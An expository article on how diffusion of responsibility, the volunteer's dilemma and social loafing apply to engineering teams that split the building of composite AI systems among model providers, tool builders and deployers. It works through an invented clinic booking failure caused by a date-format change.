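# Diffusion of responsibility among engineering teams building composite AI systems

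## Composite AI systems and four meanings of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility is the drop in a person's sense of duty to act when others could also act. Psychologists first studied it in experiments on bystanders to emergencies. The same situation arises among engineers who build composite AI systems, in which one company makes the model, others make the tools that connect it to calendars, databases or payment services, and another runs the application people use. When such a system fails, engineers in several companies may have known of the risk, and any of them could have dealt with it.

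Claims about these engineers often fail to distinguish between people feeling less responsible in a group, people doing less, and the product becoming less safe. Each can happen without the next. An engineer who feels no duty to run a test may still run it because the release checklist requires it, and a test that one team skips does no harm if another team has run it.

### How the parts fit together

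The model provider trains a model and offers it to other companies. Tool builders write the software that lets the model use data and other programs. The deployer puts the finished system into use and often writes the application around the model, including the instructions the model receives, the screens people see, and the limits on what the system may do. These organizations form an AI supply chain. "Upstream" means closer to the model's creation, and "downstream" means closer to the final use.

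The word "deployer" has no settled meaning. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reserve it for a company that adapts a model to a particular purpose. They point out that the EU's AI Act applies it to the organization that uses the finished system.

A programmer who uses an ordinary software library writes each call to it, so the code determines what runs and when. With many AI connectors, no programmer specifies in advance which action will follow which message. These connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the model provider Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A connector supplies a list of actions it can perform, such as creating an appointment, and the application gives the model this list along with the user's message. The model generates a request for one of the actions, with the necessary details, and the application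 forwards the request to the connector, which carries it out.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 such applications on GitHub. The protocol governs the messages between application and connector but leaves the application's developers to decide the rest, including whether a person must approve an action first. Only 37.2% of the applications wait for approval, but 90.8% log at least part of what happens, so a developer can usually trace a wrong action afterwards.

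That gap matters more as connectors do more. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Stein that followed 177,436 tools. The share of tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Connectors also keep changing while applications rely on them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) gathered 9,273 past versions of 515 connectors, about 18 each.

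Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge and control divide along the chain. Once tool builders join the picture, the division looks roughly like this:

| Party | Can change | Knows best | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model, and when a new version replaces the old | The model's limits and known failures | How a particular deployer uses the model |
| Tool builder | The connector's code and the actions it offers | How a request becomes an action | What the user originally asked for |
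| Deployer | The instructions, the approval steps, the choice of model and connector | The users, and the setting where harm would occur | How the model works inside, and failures that only upstream companies know about |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organization at the end of the chain may not know about a risk. Companies upstream may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realize that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way the parts interact and appear only once the system is running. More disclosure would help with the first problem but do little for the third. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) similarly argues that auditing each component in turn cannot reconstruct a harm that arose across developers, platforms and deployers.

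HubSpot's Breeze is a real case of divided control. Businesses use it to build their own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through tools with little supervision). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 30 prominent agents documented as of December 31, 2025. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer decides what the agent does and whether anyone must approve its actions. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. ChatGPT Agent has a simpler structure because OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it and can see how people use it, although even OpenAI has limited control over outside tools.

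Companies publish the least safety testing where control of an agent is divided. Only four of the 30 agents have a safety report on the agent itself rather than on the model inside it, and all four come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train their own models. The index covers only public documents, so other companies may well test their agents without publishing the results.

### A few suppliers and many users

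*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships among 4,520 organizations, using news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. Chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC are furthest upstream. Cloud companies, data suppliers and model providers come next, then application builders, and finally the businesses and people who use the products. Many kinds of firms supply tools and evaluations along the way. The term "chain" is loose because a company can hold more than one position. Microsoft, for example, sells computing power to OpenAI and also puts OpenAI's models into its own products. ByteDance has used those models through a license from Microsoft's cloud business.

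The best-connected tenth of companies hold 80% of the ties on the map and 84.6% of the ties that concern models. These figures count relationships mentioned in public documents, not market share. The search also began from 36 model providers, so it was bound to find them near the center. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but this trend is less well established than the present concentration because their measures disagree. Two support the conclusion, but a third, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same degree of concentration, has also gone up, which means that ties have spread out.

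The agents in the index show the same dependence, since nearly all of them run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A change to one of these models can affect many applications at once, most of them unknown to the engineers who made the change.

AI also now writes much of the code. In September 2026, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

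Coding agents move the engineer's work toward checking. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so part of the gain did not reach the finished software. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, found that agents did much more of the work in 2026 than in 2025, while accountability stayed with the human developers. Their study is exploratory and draws on the writings of four early adopters and a later survey, and they do not generalize from it statistically.

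### The booking example

An invented case shows how a composite system can fail while every part works as intended. A clinic in Chicago offers patients a booking assistant. A model provider supplies the model, and a tool builder supplies the connector to the clinic's calendar. The clinic is the deployer, and its software team writes the application that joins the model to the connector. A patient names a day, the model writes the date into a request, and the connector books the first free appointment on that day.

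At first the model writes March 4, 2027 as 2027-03-04. After the provider updates it, the model writes the same date as 2027-03-04T00:00Z, which means midnight UTC at the start of March 4. The connector converts times to the clinic's local time, and in Chicago that moment is 6 p.m. on March 3. The assistant tells patients their appointment is on Thursday, but the calendar shows Wednesday, so they arrive a day late.

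Every component still meets its own specification. The provider's specification requires a valid date in the international standard format, and both versions meet that requirement. The connector must accept either version and convert times to local time. The application must pass requests along unchanged. All three teams' own tests pass.

An end-to-end test that asked the assistant for a Thursday appointment and then checked the calendar would have caught the fault. The provider could have tried the new model with common connectors before releasing it, the tool builder could have run its connector against the new model on the day it came out, and the clinic's team could have made a trial booking after the update. None of them did, for understandable reasons. The provider's engineers had never heard of the clinic, the tool builder had changed nothing, and the clinic's team assumed that the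 two software companies had tested their own products.

### Four meanings of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies four of them to AI. A party may have caused the wrong bookings (causal responsibility), may have had the task of preventing them (role responsibility), may have to answer for them (moral responsibility), or may have to pay for them (legal liability).

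Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome. Here the set includes the new date format, the conversion to local time, and an application that forwards requests without checking them. Without any one of these, the patient would have been given the correct day, Thursday. All three companies therefore caused the failure. The test does not rank them, although the provider's update is the easiest cause to notice because it came last.

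An AI agent might belong in that set too, if it drafted the connector's conversion code. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but they argue that it can't be morally responsible or liable because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. If the conversion code is at fault, the questions of who is morally responsible and who is liable return to the engineer who approved the draft and the company that built the tool.

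Nobody was responsible for preventing the failure. Each company tested its own part, and no contract, job description or checklist mentioned a trial booking. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same four meanings to safety-critical AI, lists unassigned, duplicated and uncommunicated responsibilities as types of failure. Responsibility for the booking test could also be duplicated, if two companies both had it on their lists, or uncommunicated, if a contract gave it to the clinic but nobody told the clinic's software team. Even when a task is assigned, the assignment may not be sensible. Porter and colleagues say a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A duty on the provider to test every clinic's calendar would not be achievable, because its engineers have no access to those calendars.

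Accountability for the failure means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The clinic's director will probably call in the head of the clinic's software team, who is within reach. Whether that person deserves blame is a separate question. Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame are that the person helped cause the outcome, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Most of the argument here would be about foresight. If the provider never announced the change in dates, nobody at the clinic could have predicted it. But they could easily have predicted that a model update might break something, and a trial booking guards against that danger without anyone having to guess what will break.

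Who pays depends on the law and contracts. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, a patient would have to show that the clinic owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. But an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it, as *What's my role?* observes, and a contract can require a company to pay for a failure it had no part in. Porter and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they treat causation as necessary for liability in general.

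The four meanings can thus apply to different parties. Suppose the tool builder had agreed to test its connector against every new model but skipped the test. Testing was then the tool builder's task, although the provider's update was also a cause. The head of the clinic's software team still has to explain the bookings to the director, and the clinic still compensates the patients.

An allocation scheme is any rule that determines who must prevent, answer for or pay for a failure. It can shift one of these burdens without shifting the others. If the clinic signs a clause accepting all losses from wrong bookings, it takes on the cost, but the clause doesn't assign anyone to run a trial booking, and the clinic's engineers may never read it. If the clinic names one engineer as the owner of that test, the engineer takes on the task, but the same party still pays for wrong bookings. Companies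 and governments can choose among legal duties, contract terms, codes of ethics, named owners and sanctions. In interviews that Cen and colleagues cite, engineers take responsibility only for the components they directly control. The question is which allocation schemes change what such engineers do, such as whether anyone runs the test in the booking example.

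## Diffusion of responsibility in groups

Social psychologists have since the 1960s studied situations like the clinic's missing trial booking, where several people could act, one person's action would be enough, and nobody in particular has to act. Most of the experiments put strangers in sudden emergencies, so applying the results to engineers takes some care.

### The seizure experiment

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbors had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. Later researchers have disputed this account, as Barleben and O'Mahony note in *Bystander Effect*, but commentators at the time took it as proof that city life made people callous. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested a different explanation, that each witness was less likely to act because others were present.

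Darley and Latané's participants were students at New York University. Each sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the personal problems of college life. The other students they heard were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had promised not to listen. In one recording, a young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and fell silent. Darley and Latané timed how long each participant took to leave the room and report the seizure, and they ended the session after six minutes.

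What they varied was the number of other people the student believed were listening:

| Group size, including the victim | Other witnesses | Students tested | Reported before the victim fell silent | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 6 | 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Secondary accounts often get the group sizes wrong, partly because the original sizes include the victim. A six-person group had five witnesses, made up of the student and four recorded voices. The results also give 62% twice, as the share of students in three-person groups who reported the seizure before the victim fell silent and as the share in six-person groups who ever reported it. Some retellings therefore attach the figure to the largest group. Every student who believed they were the only witness eventually went for help.

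The samples were small, and the 31% is four students out of 13. Even so, differences this large would arise less than one time in 50 if group size had no effect.

Darley and Latané concluded that people feel less responsible when there are other witnesses, but they didn't measure this feeling directly. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had made no difference to them. Their answers to a checklist of thoughts they might have had didn't vary with group size either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do less when others could act, but only indirect evidence that they feel less responsible. The students who didn't get help were not indifferent, since many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students had never decided against helping and were still conflicted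 when the session ended.

### Diffusion, misread calm and fear of judgment

People in groups also fail to act for reasons other than diffusion of responsibility. In pluralistic ignorance, people who are unsure whether something is wrong see that the others are calm and conclude that all is well, although the others are calm for the same reason. People may also be fairly sure that something is wrong but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish.

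The seizure experiment separates diffusion from these fairly well. The students could not see or hear one another react, so there was no calm to misread, and no other witness could watch them leave the room. They did worry about overreacting and spoiling the experiment, but a lone witness had the same worry. What the experiment can't do is take diffusion itself apart. Darley and Latané mention a shared duty, a shared blame if things go badly, and the thought that somebody has probably gone for help already. Any of these could have kept a student in the room. (Social loafing, or putting less effort into a shared task than into a solitary one, is a separate effect.)

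The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose that after the model update an engineer at the clinic posts an odd timestamp in a channel that twenty people read, and nobody replies. If each of them takes the silence to mean that the timestamp is harmless, a note from the provider about the new date format would solve the problem. If they all see that someone should investigate but expect a colleague to do it, the note would not help, and somebody has to ask one of them to investigate. If a junior engineer has guessed the cause but is afraid of being wrong in public, a private way to raise it would help more than either.

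### How strong the effect is

An email experiment is closer to that work channel than the intercom is. In *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*, Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022) sent students in Palermo a message in which a former student asked for a set of lecture slides. Of the students who saw a single recipient, 18 of 50 sent the slides, compared with 5 of 40 who saw 14 other recipients. When the message discussed altruism and solidarity before making the request, this gap disappeared, and 16 of 41 sole recipients helped, as did 19 of 44 students who saw other names. The samples are small, and students who never opened the email were counted as not helping.

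Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants in *The Bystander-Effect*. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), which is a modest effect. By a standard conversion, the drop from 85% to 31% in the seizure experiment is about four times as large.

In the meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, the bystander effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. Their explanation is that people recognize a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly, and that the agitation it causes moves them to help. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer and described in The Psychologist, a man who was with a woman turned violent. When the man was skinny, half of the participants who sat alone went to help her, against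 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025) write in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. The meta-analysis supports only the weaker claim that danger shrinks the effect and in some cases removes it.

Most software faults don't seem like dangerous emergencies. A wrong date in a calendar alarms nobody, and investigating it takes an engineer an afternoon. In both respects, a missing test resembles the situations in which bystanders hold back most.

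People may also hold back because someone better qualified is nearby. Kono, Takaishi and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, asked 1,088 people in Japan what they would do if a stranger collapsed at a train station. With no staff in sight, 33.5% were willing to use a defibrillator, compared with 27.4% when station staff or guards were in view. These are stated intentions. Darley and Latané saw no such effect when one of the recorded voices claimed experience in an emergency ward, though they tested this on only five students. If the effect is real, a small software team that builds on a famous company's model may be especially likely to assume that the company's experts have tested it.

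### One person's reluctance and the group's failure

The clinic's patients need only any one engineer to run the test. If each of n people acts independently with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A larger group can therefore be at least as safe as a lone person, even though each member is less likely to act.

Darley and Latané made this calculation for their own results. Based on the shares who had reported by the end of the seizure, a victim had an 85% chance of help with one witness, 86% with two, and 84% with five. The groups differed in how quickly help came. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, while nobody in a group of five would have. The same calculation applies to the email about the slides. If 15 real people had each responded at the rate of one in eight, the sender would have had about an 87%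 chance of getting the slides, compared with 36% from writing to one person.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and the odds of intervention rose by about 10% with each additional bystander. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing even though someone nearly always helped. The study counted a calming gesture as an intervention, and the footage came from nightlife and business districts, so the figure might be lower under a stricter definition or in other places. The study also had no lone bystanders for comparison, so it did not test the bystander effect itself.

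Whether a group does better than one person depends on how many people would act if they were alone. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) compares the two in 80 studies, using Fischer and colleagues' data. Help was more likely from a lone person in 32 studies and from a group in the other 48. Lone people did better when more than about 80% of them helped. At such rates, a person alone is very likely to act, while members of a group leave the job to one another. When fewer lone people help, a larger group's main advantage is that it is more likely to include someone willing.

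Campos-Mercade also tested this in the laboratory. One, two or three people started with €10 each, and any of them could pay €3 to ensure that another person, who had nothing, received €5. Participants who had paid when deciding alone became less likely to pay in a group when they knew that most of the people they might be grouped with had also paid when alone. Campos-Mercade applies the result to whistleblowing. Several witnesses are more likely than one to produce a report of malpractice if few employees would risk retaliation, but less likely if most would. By the same reasoning, a team of conscientious engineers could lose more by sharing a duty than a careless team would.

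Even when someone in a group acts, they may not be able to prevent harm. Levine and colleagues counted 205 verbal interventions by bystanders while a police officer was killing George Floyd, and none persuaded the officers to stop. The bystanders had no authority over the officers. A tool builder who reports a fault in a model likewise depends on the provider to correct it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

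*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the bystander's problem as a game. Each of n people decides whether to act, at the same time and without talking to the others. If at least one person acts, everyone gains b. Each person who acts also loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything.

A person who knew what the others would do would act if nobody else was going to, and stay idle otherwise. Since the players are all in the same position and can't agree on who should act, the natural solution to look for is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing strategy alone.

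Let q be the probability that any one person stays idle. A person who acts receives b − c for certain. A person who stays idle receives b unless all n − 1 others stay idle too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so idling is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. People will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b. Each person therefore stays idle with probability

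q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the chance that all n of them do so is

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are:

| People | Each one stays idle | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 31.6% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 63.1% | 6.3% |
| 30 | 92.4% | 9.2% |
| 300 | 99.2% | 9.9% |

For any one player, the chance that all the others stay idle is c/b, or 10%, whatever the size of the group. Players idle more often in larger groups, which keeps this chance constant. The chance that nobody acts is this 10% multiplied by the player's own chance of idling, which approaches 100% as the group grows. The risk of total inaction therefore rises toward 10% but never exceeds it. A lone person would always act, since acting gains b − c and idling gains nothing.

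In the booking example, where a trial booking would cost any of the three teams a tenth of what it is worth to them, the formula implies that 3.2% of model updates would go untested. If the provider updated its model every month and the teams made a new decision each time, there would be about a 32% chance of at least one untested update in a year. If automation cut the cost of the test to a hundredth of the benefit, the share of untested updates would fall to 0.1%, even if the engineers felt no more responsible than before.

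The players in the game all know that there is a job to do, but the engineers in the clinic's case may not have known that a test was needed. If they didn't, they weren't leaving it to others.

The stakes are also unequal, since wrong bookings hurt the clinic far more than they hurt a model provider with thousands of customers. If the clinic alone stands to gain more than the test costs, and knows it, the clinic is like a lone witness and should run the test. But suppose the test costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of the three companies. Together they would gain 18, yet none would pay for the test even if it were certain that the others wouldn't, so their inaction doesn't come from counting on each other. The companies would need to split the cost or pay one of them to do the work, and a stronger sense of duty among their engineers would be a poor substitute.

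In the game, one volunteer is enough, but in practice the provider's test with common connectors might miss a fault that the clinic's trial booking would catch. Real engineers can also talk to each other, and once they do, the game has other stable outcomes, in which one team runs the test and the rest rely on it. The chosen team has no reason to back out, because it would save c but lose b by skipping the test. A rule that names a team makes one of these outcomes easier to reach.

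### What people do when they play the game

Laboratory experiments support only part of the theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer, contrary to its prediction. They could account for this by adding random noise to people's choices. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade found a similar pattern when timing mattered. People in larger groups helped later and less often, yet those in need got help sooner and more often. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, people gave less when others could also give, but the recipient still ended up with more. Not every experiment finds that individuals volunteer less as groups grow. In *Yes, I'll do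 it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had participants play once in groups of three to about 100 and saw no steady fall in volunteering with group size.

One reason is that people differ in ways the simple game leaves out. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to all but one member of a group, and let the others volunteer to give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member would get nearly as much. Only the first volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered as soon as they could, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who helps. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the whole room would learn who had paid. Between 17% and 42% refused even when nobody else could help.

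A few eager people are enough to overcome diffusion of responsibility in a large group. If 15% of people are eager to act, a random group of 30 has less than a 1% chance of including none of them, while a random group of three has a 61% chance. A task that none of three individual engineers clearly owns is therefore much less likely to have someone eager to take it on.

The study closest to ordinary work found no effect of team size. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people on an online labor platform to rate forum comments for hate speech, then asked each whether they would rate a second batch. If at least one member of a team agreed, everyone in the team received a €0.90 bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had three, 30 or 300 members. Most would not have done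 the extra work for free, since only 27% of a separate group agreed to do it without a bonus. When the bonus depended only on a worker's own choice, 68% agreed to rate the second batch.

These workers did not reason like the players in the game. Those in teams of 300 put the chance that somebody else would volunteer at 71% on average, when it was practically certain. Workers who thought somebody else would probably volunteer were also more willing to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of free-riding. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that these workers did not want to seem selfish. Team size did have an effect when the researchers made clear to other workers that volunteering served no purpose beyond the bonus. Engineers may likewise be less likely to leave a test to others if they believe it protects someone than if they think it is a formality.

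High volunteering wastes effort. In a team of 300, roughly 160 people offered to do a job that needed one. Companies waste effort in the same way when they each repeat the same test, and they may still leave another test undone.

### Direct requests and decisive choices

Asking a particular person is a simple way to get someone in a group to act. In 1975, Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a stranger's belongings in front of bystanders. Those whom the owner had asked to watch the belongings were much more likely to step in than those who hadn't been asked. The request both singled out one witness and got that person to agree, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. A later code review trial at Meta tested singling out individual engineers. At the clinic, the equivalent would be to ask one engineer to make a trial booking after each update, and to wait for a yes, instead of sending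 a reminder to everyone involved.

Asking one person to act works less well when safety depends on everybody. Campos-Mercade describes an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) in which a mouse survived only if every member of a group made a costly choice to spare it. People were more likely to choose the mouse's death in a group than alone. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where a person's action is decisive only if nobody else acts, each participant's choice to spare the mouse mattered only if everyone else made the same choice. Each could therefore reason that the mouse would probably die anyway. The result may depend on how strongly people feel about the choice. Bartling and Özdemir, whom Campos-Mercade also cites, ran a similar experiment with donations toward leprosy surgery in India and found no drop in donations when people decided in groups. They suggest that a strong social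 norm can stop people from using the excuse that someone else would have done it.

Some safeguards in composite AI systems work only if more than one team does its part. Suppose an agent can be tricked into sending out private files unless the tool builder limits what the connector can read and the deployer also requires a person's approval. A tool builder who knows that most applications don't wait for approval may see little point in adding limits. Naming one responsible engineer at the tool builder would not remove that doubt, because the engineer would still need some assurance that the deployer will require approval.

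### From the laboratory to engineering teams

The student at the intercom had only a bystander's ordinary obligation to help. Engineers have jobs, which can settle who should run a test. A job can also give an engineer a reason to ignore everything outside the job description, as in the interviews where engineers took responsibility only for components they controlled. Employment also changes the incentives. If a trial booking takes an afternoon, the engineer loses time for assigned work while patients and the employer get the benefit, so the test can be well worth running for the company but not for the engineer who would have to run it.

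Engineers also have more time than the students did. Students who had not reported the seizure within three minutes never reported it. A software team has days or weeks, enough to get over the initial confusion and ask whether anyone has checked. But nothing alerts the team to a missing test the way the victim's cries alerted the students, and everyone can keep putting off the test without ever deciding not to write it.

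Working together repeatedly should help within a team, where colleagues notice who does the dull work and can take turns at it. Hillenbrand and colleagues deliberately ruled out reputations and personal ties, so their result doesn't depend on either. Repetition could also do harm, because a team that has seen the provider catch every fault for a year may stop making trial bookings. It would then have no warning if the provider stopped checking too.

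Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the bystanders weren't strangers. People also help more readily when they see the person in need as one of their own group. Barleben and O'Mahony describe an experiment in which Manchester United supporters came across a jogger who had fallen. They were more likely to help if he wore a United shirt than if he wore a shirt from the rival team, Liverpool. When the researchers had first encouraged them to think of themselves as football fans in general, the Liverpool shirt didn't make them less likely to help. Engineers at a tool builder might similarly do more for a clinic whose staff they have worked with than for an anonymous customer, although that experiment concerned an injured man in plain view.

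These findings suggest that diffusion is weaker inside a team than between companies, but none of the experiments compared the two. Engineers at different companies are often strangers, and the clinic's team usually can't see whether the provider or the tool builder has run a test. The students in the seizure experiment were in much the same position, since they knew that others had heard the victim but couldn't find out whether anyone had gone for help.

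## Repeated checks and reduced effort

Diffusion of responsibility can mean that nobody runs a test because each team leaves it to another, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Social loafing occurs when, for example, the provider, the tool builder and the clinic all test the booking assistant after the model update, but each tests less carefully because the other two are testing as well. This is harder to spot than a skipped test because all three checklists show a completed test.

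### When people loaf

In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others were clapping or pulling with them. Drawing on a 1993 meta-analysis of such studies by Karau and Williams, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the loss of effort as moderate and ties it mainly to whether anyone can identify and judge each person's contribution. People also loaf more when they see little value in the task, expect a coworker to do it well, or are duplicating someone else's work.

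A clinic that tests a model from a well-known provider has a capable partner whose work it may be repeating, so its engineers would be tempted to put in less effort. But working with others can also raise effort. People tend to do simple, well-practiced tasks better when others are present, they compete when individual results are visible, and they sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner. The general research therefore can't settle whether people put more or less effort into a check when it is the second one.

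### The arithmetic of redundancy

Hospitals often have two radiologists read the same mammogram, or two nurses work out the same dose, because one may catch what the other misses. If two checkers find shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and their misses are independent, the pair finds

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

A checker who finds 70% of faults misses 30%. A second checker of equal skill misses 30% of those, or 9% of the total, so the pair finds 91%. The gain shrinks if either of them relaxes:

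| First checker finds | Second checker finds | Together they find |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (no second checker) | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 91% |
| 70% | 50% | 85% |
| 45% | 45% | 69.75% |

If only one checker relaxes, the pair still finds at least as many faults as the other checker would alone. Two equally relaxed checkers do worse than one careful checker only if each finds less than about 45.2% of the faults, a drop of more than a third from their normal performance. Moderate loafing would therefore reduce the benefit of a second check without eliminating it.

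Shared blind spots can do as much damage as lost effort. For example, two teams might test the booking assistant on computers set to UTC, where midnight UTC never shifts to the wrong day. If each team still finds 70% of all faults but neither can see a fifth of them, each finds 87.5% of the visible faults, and together they find 78.75% of the total instead of 91%. A third team with the same setup would raise this to 79.8%, and no number of such teams could get past 80%. Setting one computer to Chicago time would help the teams more than working harder.

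AI may create blind spots of this kind when the same model writes and reviews code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, one of whom warned that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it." This is one developer's opinion, but nearly all prominent agents run on models from three companies, so a tool builder and a deployer could easily use the same model to write their tests.

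### Two inspectors, one after the other

Cymek ran experiments to measure how effort changes when two people make the same check in turn. Participants searched 320 blurred, mammogram-like images for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them. They could sharpen only a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it, so Cymek could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek calculated team scores afterwards by combining individual results.

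In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, inspectors could not see each other's marks. Team members examined about as much of each image as people working alone, and took about as long. People working alone found 40% of the targets and teams found 71%, slightly more than the 64% or so expected from two people working independently. Teams also raised more false alarms, three per session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

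In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks they thought were their partner's. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for three quarters of the session and then stop, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.02 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.89 seconds. Neither group differed significantly from people working alone, who spent 7.62 seconds. The experiment therefore did not show social loafing in the strict sense, which means making less effort in a team than alone. First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew a partner would see their marks, which would explain part of the gap between first and second inspectors. Teams found 67% of the last nine targets, and people working alone found 36%.

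With about 20 people in each group, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences between groups, so they may have missed milder loafing. Earlier studies that Cymek describes did find loafing. In one, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who received a highly reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less than people working alone, although the teams still caught more defects. In another, two people watched an automated system at the same time, and together they did not check significantly more of its decisions than one person did. A second checker can add nothing, perhaps especially when people are busy and nobody has to check first.

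### Checking after a machine

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected and marked. Every defect was marked for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five of the 24 defects were left unmarked.

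Participants who checked after the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Yet the two groups searched about as much of each board, took about as long, and reported feeling similarly responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants who followed the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

The evidence for this is modest, because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Something other than loafing could also explain the difference. People working alone had been finding defects all along, while people in the robot group encountered no unmarked defects until the last quarter. Inspectors tend to miss things that rarely turn up, so the robot group may have stopped expecting to find anything. A clinic's engineers could become less alert in the same way if the provider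 had fixed nearly every fault before they saw it.

Assuming that participants kept all the robot's correct marks, they and the robot together would still have caught about 98% of the defects, compared with 80% for people working alone. But the reduced attention roughly doubled the number of defects that both missed, from 0.8 to 1.7 per session.

### When more guards reduce security

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire for three reasons. A single event may defeat all the safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. People may shirk because others are on duty. People who feel better protected may also take more risks.

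*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) illustrates common-mode failure with a DC-10 airliner whose backup hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Norman's example of shirking is less convincing. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the mistake. But nobody knows how a smaller group would have done, and the reviewers may have shared a blind spot instead of leaving the work to one another.

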